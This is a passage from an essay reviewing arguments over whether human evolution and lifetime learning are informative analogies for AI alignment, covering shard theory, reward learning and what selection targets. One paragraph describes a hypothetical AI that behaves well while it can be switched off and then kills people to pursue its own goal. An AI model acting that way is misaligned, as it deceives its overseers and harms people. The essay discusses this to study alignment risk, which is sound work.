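Cannell gave such a report himself in the comments on his own post, where he wrote that "we'd hope" for some eventual separation from the drive to multiply, since otherwise people would multiply forever. TekhneMakre answered that this hope was exactly the misalignment they had been arguing about. Cannell granted that he was somewhat misaligned with literally copying DNA, though not completely, since he was about to have a child, and added that it hardly mattered because he was not a species.

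TekhneMakre changed position on one point and stopped calling people misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no goals. TekhneMakre now uses the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that tries to achieve another. The warning about AI remains much the same.

### The missing ruins

Cannell also argues from the lack of evidence for extinct intelligent species. If high intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, he argues, there should be traces of species that died out this way, such as intelligent dinosaurs that vanished suddenly or ruined cities built by ancestors of the elephant. He knows of none, and concludes that evolution succeeded with brains at the first attempt.

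Human survival may be weak evidence here, because humans could only ever observe a world in which their own line had survived, whether such survival was common or extremely rare. Cannell raises this problem himself, and it is why he appeals to ruins. The existence of people today guarantees that their own ancestors kept reproducing, but it guarantees nothing about other lineages, such as dinosaurs.

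That deals with the selection effect, but leaves very few cases to learn from. Even if nine in ten species with human-like technology lost interest in reproducing, there would be no ruins if no species before ours had developed such technology. A commenter on Cannell's post lists three possible explanations for the lack of ruins: misalignment is rare; misalignment is common among intelligent species, but intelligence itself is rare; or the first intelligent species usually moves beyond biology altogether, so there is never a second. The commenter favours a mixture of the last two, and the absence of ruins gives no reason to prefer the first. That absence therefore adds very little evidence to the single case of humans, whose survival people were bound to observe.

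### The drives people still have

The alternative title of Sotala's 2023 post, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, states his conclusion. He reaches it by asking which desires evolution selected for and whether people still have them, so his argument doesn't depend on how many people there are.

Sotala begins with a passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that a fast burst of technology, including contraception, had broken the alignment between human motives and reproduction. Sotala says this assumes that effective ways to limit families are recent, that people used to have and raise children mainly because they wanted sex, and that people have only lately begun to put so many other things ahead of children. He thinks all three assumptions are false. Cannell supports him on the first, noting that condom-like devices go back at least 5,000 years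 and that many tribal peoples knew of herbal methods of birth control.

Sotala argues that the second assumption fails because a desire for sex could never have been enough. A human baby needs years of care and dies if adults neglect it. So people must also have evolved a desire to have children and a desire to look after them, including children who aren't their own. Contraception lets people have sex without having babies, but the other two desires remain, and surveys suggest that most people still have or want children.

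As for the third, Sotala thinks that evolution gave people many desires, including those for sex, children and art, and a complicated way of weighing them that depends on culture and surroundings. His main source, *The Anthropology of Childhood*, contrasts foragers with farmers. Children in foraging societies are a burden well into their teens, and their parents want fewer of them. Farm children start work young, and farming families are larger. Sotala adds Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern people to the habits of foragers. If that is right, people today have small families because they still weigh their desires in the way that evolved, in conditions a little like those of foragers.

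Several commenters were unconvinced. One pointed out that forager societies, whatever they preferred, had enough children to replace themselves, which many rich societies don't. People could therefore still be weighing children against other goods in the old way, but with a result that selection would never have favoured. Sotala replied that birth rates have been falling for only a short time and may not go on falling. He gives more weight to the fact that most individuals still want children and deliberately try to have them.

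Another reader asked what it would take for Sotala to be wrong. "Evolution selected for two eyes, and people have two eyes" is true of any trait that has survived. If every choice counts as some evolved desire outweighing another, it's hard to see what would count as a failure. The same reader then suggested that the claim does have content, because people in such different surroundings might not have still valued the same sorts of thing. This seems right. Selection for caring about children mostly produced parents who love their children, but it might have produced creatures who cared only about some cue that used to go with children, and who lost interest when the cue disappeared.

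Sotala thinks that training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting people to care about their children than like selecting them for fitness in the abstract. He suggests that the AI might even do better than people have, because humans neglect their desire for children in favor of other desires that evolution gave them, and an AI trained only for human values would have no competing desires. He calls this weak evidence and advises caution about arguing from the analogy in either direction.

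### Infanticide among foragers

Sotala cites infanticide as evidence that people have always limited their families. *The Anthropology of Childhood* reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about one-fifth of their children because both parents had to provide for and guard every child while moving through dangerous jungle. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, women commonly had several brief affairs before settling into a stable relationship, and often buried babies from these affairs immediately after birth. In fieldwork published in 1984, Bugos and McCarthy found that 54 of 141 Ayoreo births (38%) ended in infanticide.

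Sotala takes these figures from the book, which took them from the ethnographers. One commenter suspected that he had picked extreme cases, and doubted that ancient societies in general killed more than one child in three. The doubt is reasonable, since a few South American peoples of the twentieth century may not resemble the foragers among whom human drives evolved. The book also cites a survey of several foraging societies, which found that infanticide was closely associated with the difficulty of carrying more than one small child from camp to camp. So the Ayoreo were not the only people who practiced infanticide, though their rate may have been unusually high.

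Gwern Branwen, who raised the case of the sperm donors, rejects the comparison between infanticide and contraception. By the time of an infanticide, the mother has already gone through pregnancy and birth, which he calls "outrageously fatal and metabolically expensive". Contraception avoids both, and he argues that this is why its arrival has had huge effects everywhere.

Sotala answered that he had never meant they were equivalent, or that infanticide had no serious drawbacks. Pregnancy may also be less deadly than Branwen suggests. One reply in the thread cites a German midwife who recorded a single maternal death in 350 births. At that rate, a woman who gave birth eight times would have a little over a 2% risk of dying. One midwife's records are weak evidence about foragers, but most of Branwen's point doesn't depend on the death rate, because nine months of pregnancy takes a great deal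 of food and effort even when the mother comes through it safely.

Contraception also differs from infanticide in that it bypasses one of the drives that used to keep families from shrinking too far. Love of babies discourages a parent from killing the baby in front of them, but someone who takes a pill has no baby to love yet. Sotala partly agrees. He thinks contraception let people in farming cultures bypass their taboos against infanticide, but he regards this as a return to something closer to the original human situation.

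It's also doubtful that the forager cases show people putting other goods ahead of their genes. A mother who can carry only one small child may end up with more surviving children if she doesn't try to raise two at once, and an Ayoreo woman who waited for a stable partner may have done better by her later babies. Even the Ayoreo infanticide rate is compatible with a growing population. If a woman gives birth eight times and 38% of the babies die by infanticide, about five remain. If half of these reach adulthood, she has about two and a half grown children, more than enough to replace two parents. By contrast, modern couples who stop at one child could usually raise another. So the evidence refutes the idea that limiting families is new, but it is much weaker evidence that people in the past limited them for the reasons they have now.

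### Old drives and new behaviour

The strongest criticism of Sotala came from leogao, the commenter who gave the smallpox campaign example. He agrees that people still have the drives evolution gave them, but says the warning about AI never depended on those drives changing. An AI with a drive to make tiny metal squiggles would keep people happy while they could switch it off, because that would let it go on existing and making squiggles. Once they couldn't, it would kill them and make squiggles. Only the circumstances would have changed, so the persistence of a drive is reassuring only if the drive was good from the start.

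Sotala's evidence about parental love bears on that condition, but leogao replies that some drives are much less predictable than others. He arranges them by how closely they prescribe behaviour. Breathing and blinking are at one end, where the goal and the behaviour are practically the same. A drive to make art is looser, but people who would once have painted cave walls with ground-up plants now do much the same with acrylics from a shop. Abstract drives such as curiosity are at the other end. Curiosity might have led our ancestors to try every plant to see which were edible. It now leads people to do abstract mathematics, launch rockets and attempt to build AGI, none of which evolution could have selected for directly.

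Sotala doesn't dispute this, but thinks our ancestors would have recognised the motives behind most of the new behaviour, not only in the case of smallpox. The first settlers of the Pacific islands made long sea voyages, and could have understood a story about two tribes racing to reach the moon. The Babylonians had the quadratic formula by 1600 BC, so some of them would probably have enjoyed modern mathematics. Modern readers can still understand what motivates the characters in Homer.

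Sotala also considers a harder case, a tribal warrior who admires valour, enslaves his neighbours and would find office life contemptible. Sotala argues that the warrior has the same deeper wishes as people today, such as for love, respect and power, but satisfied them by fighting and over time came to find fighting beautiful. If the warrior saw other ways to get the same things, he might come to think modern society not so bad. This argument depends on Sotala's theory that people's deep values stay fairly constant, while the strategies they learn for fulfilling them can later be revised. The theory plausibly describes many people, but Sotala offers no test of it.

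The warrior is an awkward example for Sotala's conclusion that people would generally be pleased with an AI whose drives carried over in this way. Modern people understand why he wanted glory and slaves, and his neighbours surely did too, but understanding his motives did not protect his neighbours from him.

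## What learning within a lifetime shows

Sotala's warrior learned to love battle because fighting brought him respect and power. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two alignment researchers, think this kind of learning, which happens within a person's lifetime, is the best human evidence about AI. Their shard theory tries to explain how a brain's reward system relates to the values a person ends up with. Pope discussed it on AXRP (2023), a podcast about alignment research.

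In 2022 Pope roughly estimated how much each kind of evidence should shape expectations about an AI's goals. He gave about 60% to human lifetime learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including economics and existing machine-learning results. He favoured lifetime learning over evolution partly because humanity evolved only once, while billions of people have each grown up with slightly different reward circuits and surroundings. Researchers can also watch children learn today, but can only guess at what selection favoured hundreds of thousands of years ago. Pope has since moved much of the weight to machine learning.

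Billions of people are less impressive evidence than they sound, since all of them have human brains and nearly all had a human upbringing. Pope accepts that people are a tiny sample of possible minds, but replies that evolution's single run is an even smaller sample.

### How a child comes to want sweets

Shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain. The cortex, which stores most learned knowledge, starts out more or less random. The brain learns to predict what it will sense next, and in doing so builds a model of the world. And reward strengthens whatever brain activity led up to it.

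Suppose a toddler exploring her grandmother's kitchen finds a tin and puts a sweet from it in her mouth. The sugar activates an inborn reward circuit, which strengthens the activity that came just before, such as noticing the tin and reaching for it. She is then more likely to reach for the tin the next time she sees it, but her behaviour in the bath, where there is no tin, doesn't change. This learned influence on her decisions, which is active in some contexts and inactive in others, is a shard.

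Reinforcement learning has a standard rule for how such cues gain value, which de Font Reaulx sets out in academic slides from 2026:

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

Here V(s) is the reward the learner expects after a cue s, r is the reward it receives, and V(s′) is the reward it expects after the next cue. The learner then adds δ, the surprise, to V(s). In the slides, a mouse hears a sound and receives cheese worth 1. The mouse expected no reward, so δ is 1 and the sound now predicts reward.

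The tin works the same way. After the first sweet its value rises from 0 to 1, and on the next visit the sweet is no surprise, so δ is 0. But the kitchen door now leads to something valuable. When the girl opens it and sees the tin, δ is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the door gains value too. If her grandmother empties the tin, δ is −1 and the tin's value falls back to 0. (Real learning moves by a fraction of δ each time, so all this takes many visits.)

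So far, this is ordinary conditioning. Shard theory adds that as the girl's model of the world improves, the shard attaches to her *concept* of sweets, rather than to a taste or to reward itself. At six she can suggest walking home past the sweet shop. Shard theorists say that shards "bid" for plans, meaning they make some ideas come to mind more readily because those ideas led to reward before. She has other shards, for playing and for pleasing adults, so she may set off for the shop and forget about it when she meets a friend.

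Later she may come to care about her health and choose a street without a sweet shop. The sweet shard is then activated and reinforced less often, so it loses influence. A creature that wanted reward itself would have a reason to choose that street only if it expected more reward there.

### What genes can specify

Pope claims that selection could adjust only the learning process and the reward circuits. But why couldn't genes simply build in a love of fitness or a fear of death?

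Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) compares genes to programmers who want an AI to value trees. After training, the AI will represent trees somewhere in its weights, but before training nobody knows where or in what form. So nobody can write a program in advance to read off how many trees the AI believes there are. Genes face the same obstacle with the brain. A person's concept of death forms through learning, probably at no predictable place in the cortex, so genes can't lay down a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Turner says the same of thoughts about one's family or about cheating on a partner.

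The wiring of the senses, by contrast, is predictable, so genes could connect a circuit to the cells that carry signals out of the eye and have it trigger reward at the sight of a cute face. Incest aversion fits this explanation well because it relies on cues such as a shared childhood home.

Turner considers whether genes could get around the obstacle by placing a circuit at a set distance from the visual areas, if the concept of a person always forms at about that distance. But the brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout. A circuit in the usual place would miss their concept of a person, so if caring about others depended on that circuit, they should lack that care. Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3%.

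That looks overconfident. A critic in the comments points out that evolution had built a good deal of control circuitry before the cortex existed. The cortex learns partly by predicting bodily signals that these older circuits control, so its concepts become tied to the circuits as they form. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can trigger the old fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts. Evolution may also influence what people learn in other ways. For example, an inborn tendency to stare at snake-like shapes would make it easier for children to learn to fear snakes.

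All these routes work only for things that have a typical look or a typical effect on the body, and fitness has neither. So even if Turner is wrong about fear or status, he is probably right that genes could not encode a desire for fitness. Pope compares evolution's position to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage before take-off.

Learners do not necessarily come to value something because they have the concept of it. Many people now learn about natural selection at school, and their brains go on learning from reward for another sixty years, yet hardly any of them come to value the spread of their genes. Shard theory can explain this, because thinking about gene frequencies rarely leads to reward. Pope is reassured that an AI will encounter the concept of human values during training, whereas ancestral humans had no concept of genetic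 fitness. But by the same reasoning, an AI could understand human values perfectly well and not care about them, unless training rewarded it for acting on that understanding.

### Two training runs

The analogy usually treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, when a finished system goes into use. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) objects that everyone alive today has learned from modern surroundings since birth, not from the ancestral environment. An ancient forager and a modern office worker are therefore separate training runs of much the same learner on different data. Pope expects two such runs to differ more than a single trained system would change when moved to a new environment, so confusing the two cases would make people too pessimistic about AI.

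Ice cream illustrates Pope's point. A modern child eats ice cream, her reward circuits respond, and she learns to seek it out. She did not start with a fixed taste for strawberries and honey that went wrong in the modern world. Pope's lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this is hard, because developers often use a second trained network to give the reward, and don't know exactly what it rewards.

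Pope grants a "near-total misalignment" between people and fitness but blames it on a two-level process, in which evolution adjusts genes and each brain then learns from scratch. He says no sane developer would copy this process. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn from it about their own cars. In a footnote he adds that lifetime learning isn't very informative about AI either, though he considers it much more informative than evolution.

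Even if the two-runs point is correct, the outer process is still flawed. Suppose a company trains one model successfully, then uses the same reward rule to train a second model on new data, and the second behaves badly. The first model's success would hardly show that nothing had gone wrong, since the rule worked only because of some feature of the old data. Similarly, evolution's rule of rewarding sugar worked while sugar was scarce. A commenter under *The evolution argument sucks* says that people have babies at a rate far better than chance and far worse than the optimum. He says he would probably call an AI with that relation to its training signal "inner misaligned", though he thinks the analogy is a bad one.

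So the human case is still a reason for developers to be careful about reusing a reward rule in new conditions. It gives much less reason to think that a single AI will change its aims once training ends. A company can also inspect the second model and correct the rule before training the third.

But some of the evidence doesn't fit Pope's description. American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and within about five years millions of women were taking it. Nearly all of them had grown up and learned what they wanted before the pill existed. Their situation is much closer to training followed by deployment than to two training runs.

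As far as anyone can tell, the pill did not change women's values much at first. Women who wanted sex, affection and a family of manageable size before 1960 still wanted them afterwards, and the pill made it easier to have all three. This supports Pope's belief that learned values survive a change of circumstances. It also gives Yudkowsky and Soares a better example than ice cream, because the old link between sex and children broke within a single lifetime, without anyone learning a new desire. Whether the episode is reassuring depends on whether the values that survived were the ones the outer process needed.

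### How well learned values last

Pope thinks the values people learn during their lives generally last. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and would be unlikely to wipe them out if given great power. He doesn't claim that such people are aligned with their own reward circuits. Most people would refuse to press a button that flooded their brain with reward but killed a beloved relative. They act on the values they have learned, even when those values no longer bring the most reward.

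Cocaine is a real version of the button. Many people who have never tried it avoid it because they believe it would feel wonderful and make them want more. They judge the person they might become by the values they have now. Price, the law and fear of an overdose also keep people off cocaine, so not every abstainer is protecting their values.

This protection depends on foresight, and it works best before the first dose. In shard theory's terms, a drug strengthens whatever behaviour led to taking it, and the resulting shard can come to outweigh others that took decades to form. Addicted parents sometimes neglect their children and hate themselves for it. They still love their children, but that love no longer controls enough of what they do. A new and powerful source of reward therefore threatens learned values much more than a change of environment does.

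Addictions can also fade when people's surroundings change. The sociologist Lee Robins studied American soldiers who came home from Vietnam in 1971. Nearly one in five had been addicted to heroin there, but only about 5% of those men were addicted again during their first year back. Home differed from Vietnam in many ways, including the price of heroin and the absence of a war, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered. The result fits the idea that learned wants depend on context. If they do, good habits might be lost as easily as bad ones when the context changes. An AI that learned to be considerate in the situations its developers tested might have learned it only for those situations.

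Parental love seems more stable. Many parents who move abroad for work change their language, job and daily company, yet for years they send a large part of their wages home to children they rarely see.

Sudden wealth doesn't seem to end people's attachments either. On the whole, Swedish lottery winners carried on with recognisably the same lives. Economists who followed them found that they earned only about one krona a year less from work for every 100 kronor they won. Men who won became more likely to marry and have children and less likely to divorce, though winning raised women's divorce rate for a while.

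Neither case is a severe test. Parental love is probably inborn to a considerable degree, so it is weaker evidence about learned values than a love of dogs would be. Lottery winners still need their neighbours and have to obey the law. Absolute rulers come closer to the kind of power that worries Soares, and their record is worse. In 1553 the Ottoman sultan Suleiman had his son Mustafa strangled because he had come to see him as a rival. He may have loved Mustafa, but love was not enough when a grown son could take his empire, a threat few fathers face. This is one notorious case from a court where succession was often murderous, so it can't show how often power has this effect. But it shows that a value can persist and still lose to another value once the stakes change, a possibility that Pope's example of the dog lover leaves out.

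### Objections to shard theory

Much of Pope's case would hold even if shard theory were wrong about the brain, because the two-runs point depends only on the fact that people learn. The theory matters more for his hope that developers could choose rewards that produce the values they want.

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller used genetics to argue against shard theory. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is associated with differences in their genes. Miller argues that it is high for many values, and that this contradicts a theory in which values come from learning. The contradiction is less direct than it seems, because learned values can also be heritable. If a gene variant made sugar more rewarding, children who carried it would tend to learn a stronger love of sweets, and that love would be heritable even though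 no gene coded for it directly. But shard theorists still need to explain how genes produce such differences. Without that explanation, they can't say how far upbringing explains a person's values.

Miller also takes shard theory to imply that genes shape the brain mostly before birth. One reply is that the inborn reward system itself changes as people develop, most obviously when sex drive rises at puberty. This preserves the role of learning but weakens the case for stability, because a ten-year-old's history of rewards is a poor guide to what he'll want at fifteen, even if his surroundings stay the same.

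ErisApprentice (2024) makes a different complaint in *Shard Theory*, which compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but the theory doesn't address top-down influences, where a person's existing beliefs or intentions affect what they learn. A child whose mother says that the neighbour's dog bites may become wary of it at once, without any bad experience of it. People pick up many values through language in this way, and a story about sweets and tins doesn't obviously extend to a belief in free speech.

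Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, gave the fullest appraisal of shard theory in December 2022, breaking it into nine claims. He liked its ambition and agreed that researchers need more detailed models of what goes on inside a trained system. His most basic objection was that nobody had defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one, in a network or in a person. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a proponent can credit a health shard if a recovering addict stays clean and a drug shard if he relapses.

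Chan also doubts that advanced AIs will care about things in the world and ignore reward. Early in training, many goals may earn the same reward, as "reach doors" and "reach red things" did in the maze. As developers add more kinds of task, fewer of these goals keep matching the reward, and training should increasingly favour systems that represent the reward and pursue it directly. One reply was that programmers would notice this and change the training. Chan answered that they would need a second score to decide when to stop, and would then be selecting for systems that did well on both scores.

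To support his doubts about choosing an AI's values through its rewards, Chan trained four small networks on the same arithmetic task, with the same data and settings but different random starting weights. An earlier network of this kind had learned to do the sums using five key frequencies, which are a sort of internal building block. Three of Chan's networks used four frequencies and the other used three, and the frequencies themselves differed between networks. Frequencies in an arithmetic network are very different from values, but if identical training can produce different inner workings, developers may find it hard to predict from the rewards alone what values a much larger network will learn.

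Turner later wrote that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material on shard theory. He turned to experiments, partly because he hadn't yet confirmed that real systems develop several context-dependent shards. He believes that a network trained to solve mazes gave him evidence that they do.

More recent discussion concerns AI systems that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* considers how Chan's nine claims apply to these systems. In the comments on Pope's 2023 essay, one reader asked whether they make the comparison with evolution relevant again, because they now do much of their thinking between updates to their weights. Another reader replied that training can respond to the content of the reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes.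 An AI also keeps what it has learned when it starts on a new problem, while every baby has to start over. The same reader expects the first difference to disappear, because ordinary language is not the best medium for every problem and developers will let their systems reason in something else.

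## What evolution was selecting for

Cannell and Branwen can agree on how many children people have but still disagree about whether humans have succeeded in evolutionary terms, because they use different standards. Cannell counts copies of human genes, while Branwen looks at how much of the gene pool each person's genes take up. In a footnote to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell dismisses the choice between such standards as a nitpick, since he thinks humans do well by any reasonable one. Sotala drops the idea of an overall goal and looks at the particular traits that selection favoured at each time. Katja Grace, an AI forecasting researcher at AI Impacts, suggests that natural selection favours whatever goes on existing.

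### Share of the gene pool and number of copies

TekhneMakre answered Cannell with a thought experiment about two genes. Animals with gene A reproduce slightly more than those without it, but every copy of A makes the whole species, carriers included, reproduce slightly less. Animals with gene B reproduce slightly less than those without it, but every copy of B makes the whole species reproduce slightly more.

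Some invented numbers show what happens. Suppose that without either gene each animal leaves one surviving successor, so the population is steady, and that offspring always inherit their parent's version. If p is the share of animals that carry A, let

successors of a non-carrier = 1 − 0.3p

successors of a carrier = 1.1 × (1 − 0.3p)

Carriers leave 10% more successors than non-carriers whatever p is, so A goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 96 generations. Nothing stops it from spreading, because non-carriers suffer the same harm without the benefit. Once every animal carries A, each leaves only 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 successors, and a population of a million falls to one in about 53 more generations.

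For gene B, let carriers leave 0.9 × (1 + 0.3p) successors and non-carriers 1 + 0.3p, where p is the share of the population carrying B. A species in which everyone carried B would grow by 17% a generation, but in any mixed population the non-carriers leave more young, so B disappears. Selection therefore removes B and keeps A, even though B raises the total number of copies and A lowers it. TekhneMakre grants that the two standards, share and total copies, mostly agree while a species has room to grow, since a gene usually gains share by making more copies. Under Hamilton's rule, however, A may lose share if its harm falls mainly on the carrier's own relatives, because many of them carry A too.

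Trees, an example Sotala takes from a biology textbook, are a real case of something like gene A. Among low bushes, a plant with a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water and nutrients, so trunks spread. When every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and spend energy on wood that bushes would have spent on fruit. The average plant then has fewer offspring than before trunks evolved.

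One commenter found it absurd to treat a gene's share of the population as the target, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while spreading to all ten survivors would get the highest possible score. If the species died out, the score would be unclear. Another commenter asked by what standard this counted as a failure, since avoiding extinction isn't a goal of natural selection. The first commenter's objection shows that share would be an odd thing to want, but it doesn't show that selection works in some other way.

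Cannell's better reply is that selection happens at several levels at once. A gene like A can wipe out the local groups that carry it, while groups with some defence survive, and organisms do have defences against stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the body's expense. TekhneMakre accepts this but thinks that nearly all the selection that shaped human brains took place within species. This is probably right, because a mammal species typically lasts about a million years, so a species with our generation time goes through tens of thousands of generations before it goes extinct. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* also reports an argument by the biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen that groups evolve as units only where competition inside the group is negligible and its members' evolutionary interests coincide. Some insect colonies come close to meeting this condition, but humanity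 is far from it.

Still, share of the gene pool is a less useful measure for Cannell's opponents than it looks. Shares always add up to 100%, so one person's genes can gain only if someone else's lose, and humanity as a whole can't score well or badly. By this standard, it is therefore meaningless to say that the species succeeded, as Cannell does, or that it failed. The standard can still be used to compare individuals, such as an ordinary man and a sperm donor. Sotala makes a related point in a comment on tailcalled's *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024), calling it "a bit of a category mistake" to ask about the inclusive fitness of a species.

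Another problem with using total count is that someone has to decide what to count. The pseudonymous writer Tailcalled notes that an ocean bacterium, *Pelagibacter communis*, has about 10²⁸ members, or more than a billion billion for every human. Plants, probably trees in particular, rank first by weight, and algae and grasses rank first by the energy that flows through them. One commenter suggested counting the energy a species controls, including its power stations and car engines, which would put humans first. Counting shared genes also gives strange results. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that chimpanzees share 95% of ours. Biologists avoid this problem by looking only at the gene variants that differ within a breeding population.

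This shows how easy it is to pick a measure after seeing the result, but it doesn't refute Cannell, who compares humans with other apes and whose argument requires only that humans have done well. Another reader replied to tailcalled that no claim about AI depends on humans having won. Even if there were only a few thousand humans, they would still show that a mind can know that a process made it, fully understand what the process selected it for, and still not want that thing.

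### The moth breeder

Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* approaches the question through artificial breeding. A breeder who likes pale moths has 100 of them. Of these, 36 carry two copies of a gene for light wings, 48 carry one light and one dark copy, and 16 carry two dark copies. He lets all of the first kind breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third, which makes 80 moths. If each contributes 100 eggs or sperm to the next generation, the copies add up like this:

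| | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light gene | 120 | 5,400 | 5,400 / 120 = 45 |
| Dark gene | 80 | 2,600 | 2,600 / 80 = 32.5 |
| Both together | 200 | 8,000 | 8,000 / 200 = 40 |

The light gene's share goes from 60% to

0.6 × 45/40 = 67.5%

so a gene's fitness, divided by the average, is the number by which its share gets multiplied. If the breeder applies the same rule again, about 84% of the next generation will be pale enough for him, up from 80%, and average fitness will rise from 40 to about 42.

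Fitness rises throughout, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, since he wanted pale moths. If he had preferred dark ones, the dark gene would have had the higher fitness, because fitness is a record of which genes survived selection. Sotala concludes that the trait is the target of selection, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours it. The calculation is the same if birds do the choosing instead of a breeder.

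In the wild, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths did better in sooty English cities, then pale ones did again once the air was cleaner. Sotala gives the example of a kind of bacterium that makes a poison and its antidote. It kills its rivals and takes over, but then the poison wastes energy because every survivor is immune, so strains that stop making it do better. The antidote is then wasted too and eventually disappears, which leaves the population vulnerable again to any strain that makes both. Sotala compares this to training AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, by rewarding it for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing, then for winning again. On this view, evolution didn't select humans for any single thing that they could have abandoned.

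The commenter leogao agreed with the arithmetic but not with the conclusion. The breeder picks a colour first, and that choice determines which moths reproduce. In nature, soot and birds determine which moths survive, and the population's colour follows from that. The traits are therefore not "drawn from a hat". Someone who knew that selection favours whatever helps moths survive and reproduce could have predicted the change in colour when the air cleared, whereas someone who knew only that it was favouring dark wings would have been surprised. This is a good reply, because fitness explains the change and a list of favoured traits does not. The reply also works for the bacteria. Their poison stops being useful for the same reason that an opening in Go does once every opponent has learned the answer to it, without anyone having to reverse the reward.

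Another commenter on Sotala's post thinks that the two descriptions are compatible. If animals move from a cold place to a warm one, we could say that selection favoured long fur and then short fur, or that it favoured "long fur if it's cold, otherwise short fur" the whole time. Some animals do follow a rule like this, such as the Arctic fox, which grows a thick coat every winter. In principle, we could write out fitness as an enormous list of such rules. No animal carries the full list, because unused rules decay over the generations and brains use a lot of energy. A dragonfly with a brain big enough to think about its genes would need so much energy that it would reproduce less successfully.

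The commenter concludes that selection favours every rule that would have produced the same behaviour in the conditions so far. Keeping the reward constant doesn't remove this ambiguity, which weakens Sotala's hope that AI developers will do better than evolution because they can go on rewarding one thing. In the maze with red doors, however long developers rewarded an AI for reaching doors, the rule "reach red things" would do just as well until somebody painted a door blue. Varied training tasks would help to rule out the wrong goal.

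### Reward and the size of a step

In the comments under Sotala's post, Pope draws a parallel with the REINFORCE rule, where reward, like fitness, is only a multiplier and not the target. He thinks predictions about a trained system should be based on the actions that training actually reinforced. His example is a simulated mouse, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, which kept going to that corner when researchers moved the cheese. The mouse failed to get the cheese, but its behavior was very consistent with what it had done in training.

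Pope is right about a single step, but the steps add up to something. Suppose that we average the REINFORCE update over all the actions a network might take, weighting each by its probability π(a). Since ∇ log π(a) is the same as ∇π(a)/π(a), the probabilities cancel and

Σ π(a) · G(a) · ∇ log π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) · G(a)

The right-hand side is the direction in which the network's expected reward rises fastest. So training tends to increase expected reward, just as the moths' average fitness rose from 40 to about 42. It doesn't follow that the network wants reward. But someone who knew only which actions had been reinforced, and not what earned the reward, would struggle to predict how further training would change the network, for the same reason that they couldn't predict the effect of cleaner air from a list of moth colours.

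Branwen considers the argument a minor technicality. He says it concerns methods that strengthen past behaviour and don't necessarily build in planning, whereas a system with a model of the world can predict the results of actions it hasn't tried. Such a system could in principle aim at reward itself, or at something else. It is unclear what even AlphaGo aims at. Sotala assumes that training has given it the single goal of a winning board, while leogao suspects that it has many narrower drives for different kinds of position. Leogao adds that people will need better ways of looking inside such systems to find out.

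### Existence

Humans do best under Grace's proposal. She argues that natural selection works on more than genes. In its broadest sense, it favours anything that tends to come into being and persist, including memorable ideas, tools that are easy to copy and even rocks that have rolled to the bottom of a mountain. Humans may not be spreading their genes as fast as they could, but she thinks they have a decent chance of lasting a very long time and perhaps of settling other galaxies. She finds this surprisingly good for creatures driven by urges suited to life 200,000 years ago, though she also thinks there is a large chance that humanity will destroy itself.

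One reply was that this is group selection under another name. Selection can favour individuals whose genes drive their group to extinction, as gene A does, and its equations contain no term for how long the group lasts. Grace could answer that she has deliberately chosen a broader meaning of the word. But then it becomes difficult to fail. Another reader noted that a burnt-out universe in which nothing ever happens again would persist better than anything alive.

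In a different reply, a commenter accepts that humans may last but denies that this is surprising. Staying alive and gathering resources are useful for almost any purpose, so creatures with almost any set of desires would tend to do both. The commenter would be much more hopeful about AI if its makers only wanted it to survive and spread, but they want it to do other things.

TekhneMakre uses a similar distinction against Cannell in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. "General Evolution" is the tendency of self-copying patterns, such as genes or catchy ideas, to become common. A "Lineage Evolution" is the selection that leads from the first living thing to one particular species. Humanity may suit General Evolution very well, but that process contributed little to the design of people. TekhneMakre also warns against claiming that a search was always for whatever extreme outcome it produced,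 because by that standard no search could go wrong.

We can't tell from the past which of these standards is right. As one of Cannell's critics observed, the history of life is exactly what we'd expect whether selection rewarded copies of DNA or copies of the same information in any material. If people one day move their minds into computers, that will be a disaster by the first standard and a triumph by the second.

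### Whether organisms maximise inclusive fitness

Biologists have disagreed about the analogy's first premise, that evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness. In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson, once one of the main supporters of Hamilton's theory of inclusive fitness, questioned its value in *Nature*. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, notes that 137 biologists signed one of the replies. Benjamin Allen, Nowak and Wilson went further in 2013, arguing that inclusive fitness can be defined for only a small subset of evolutionary processes and provides no universal design principle. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, accused the theory's defenders of "dubious mathematics".

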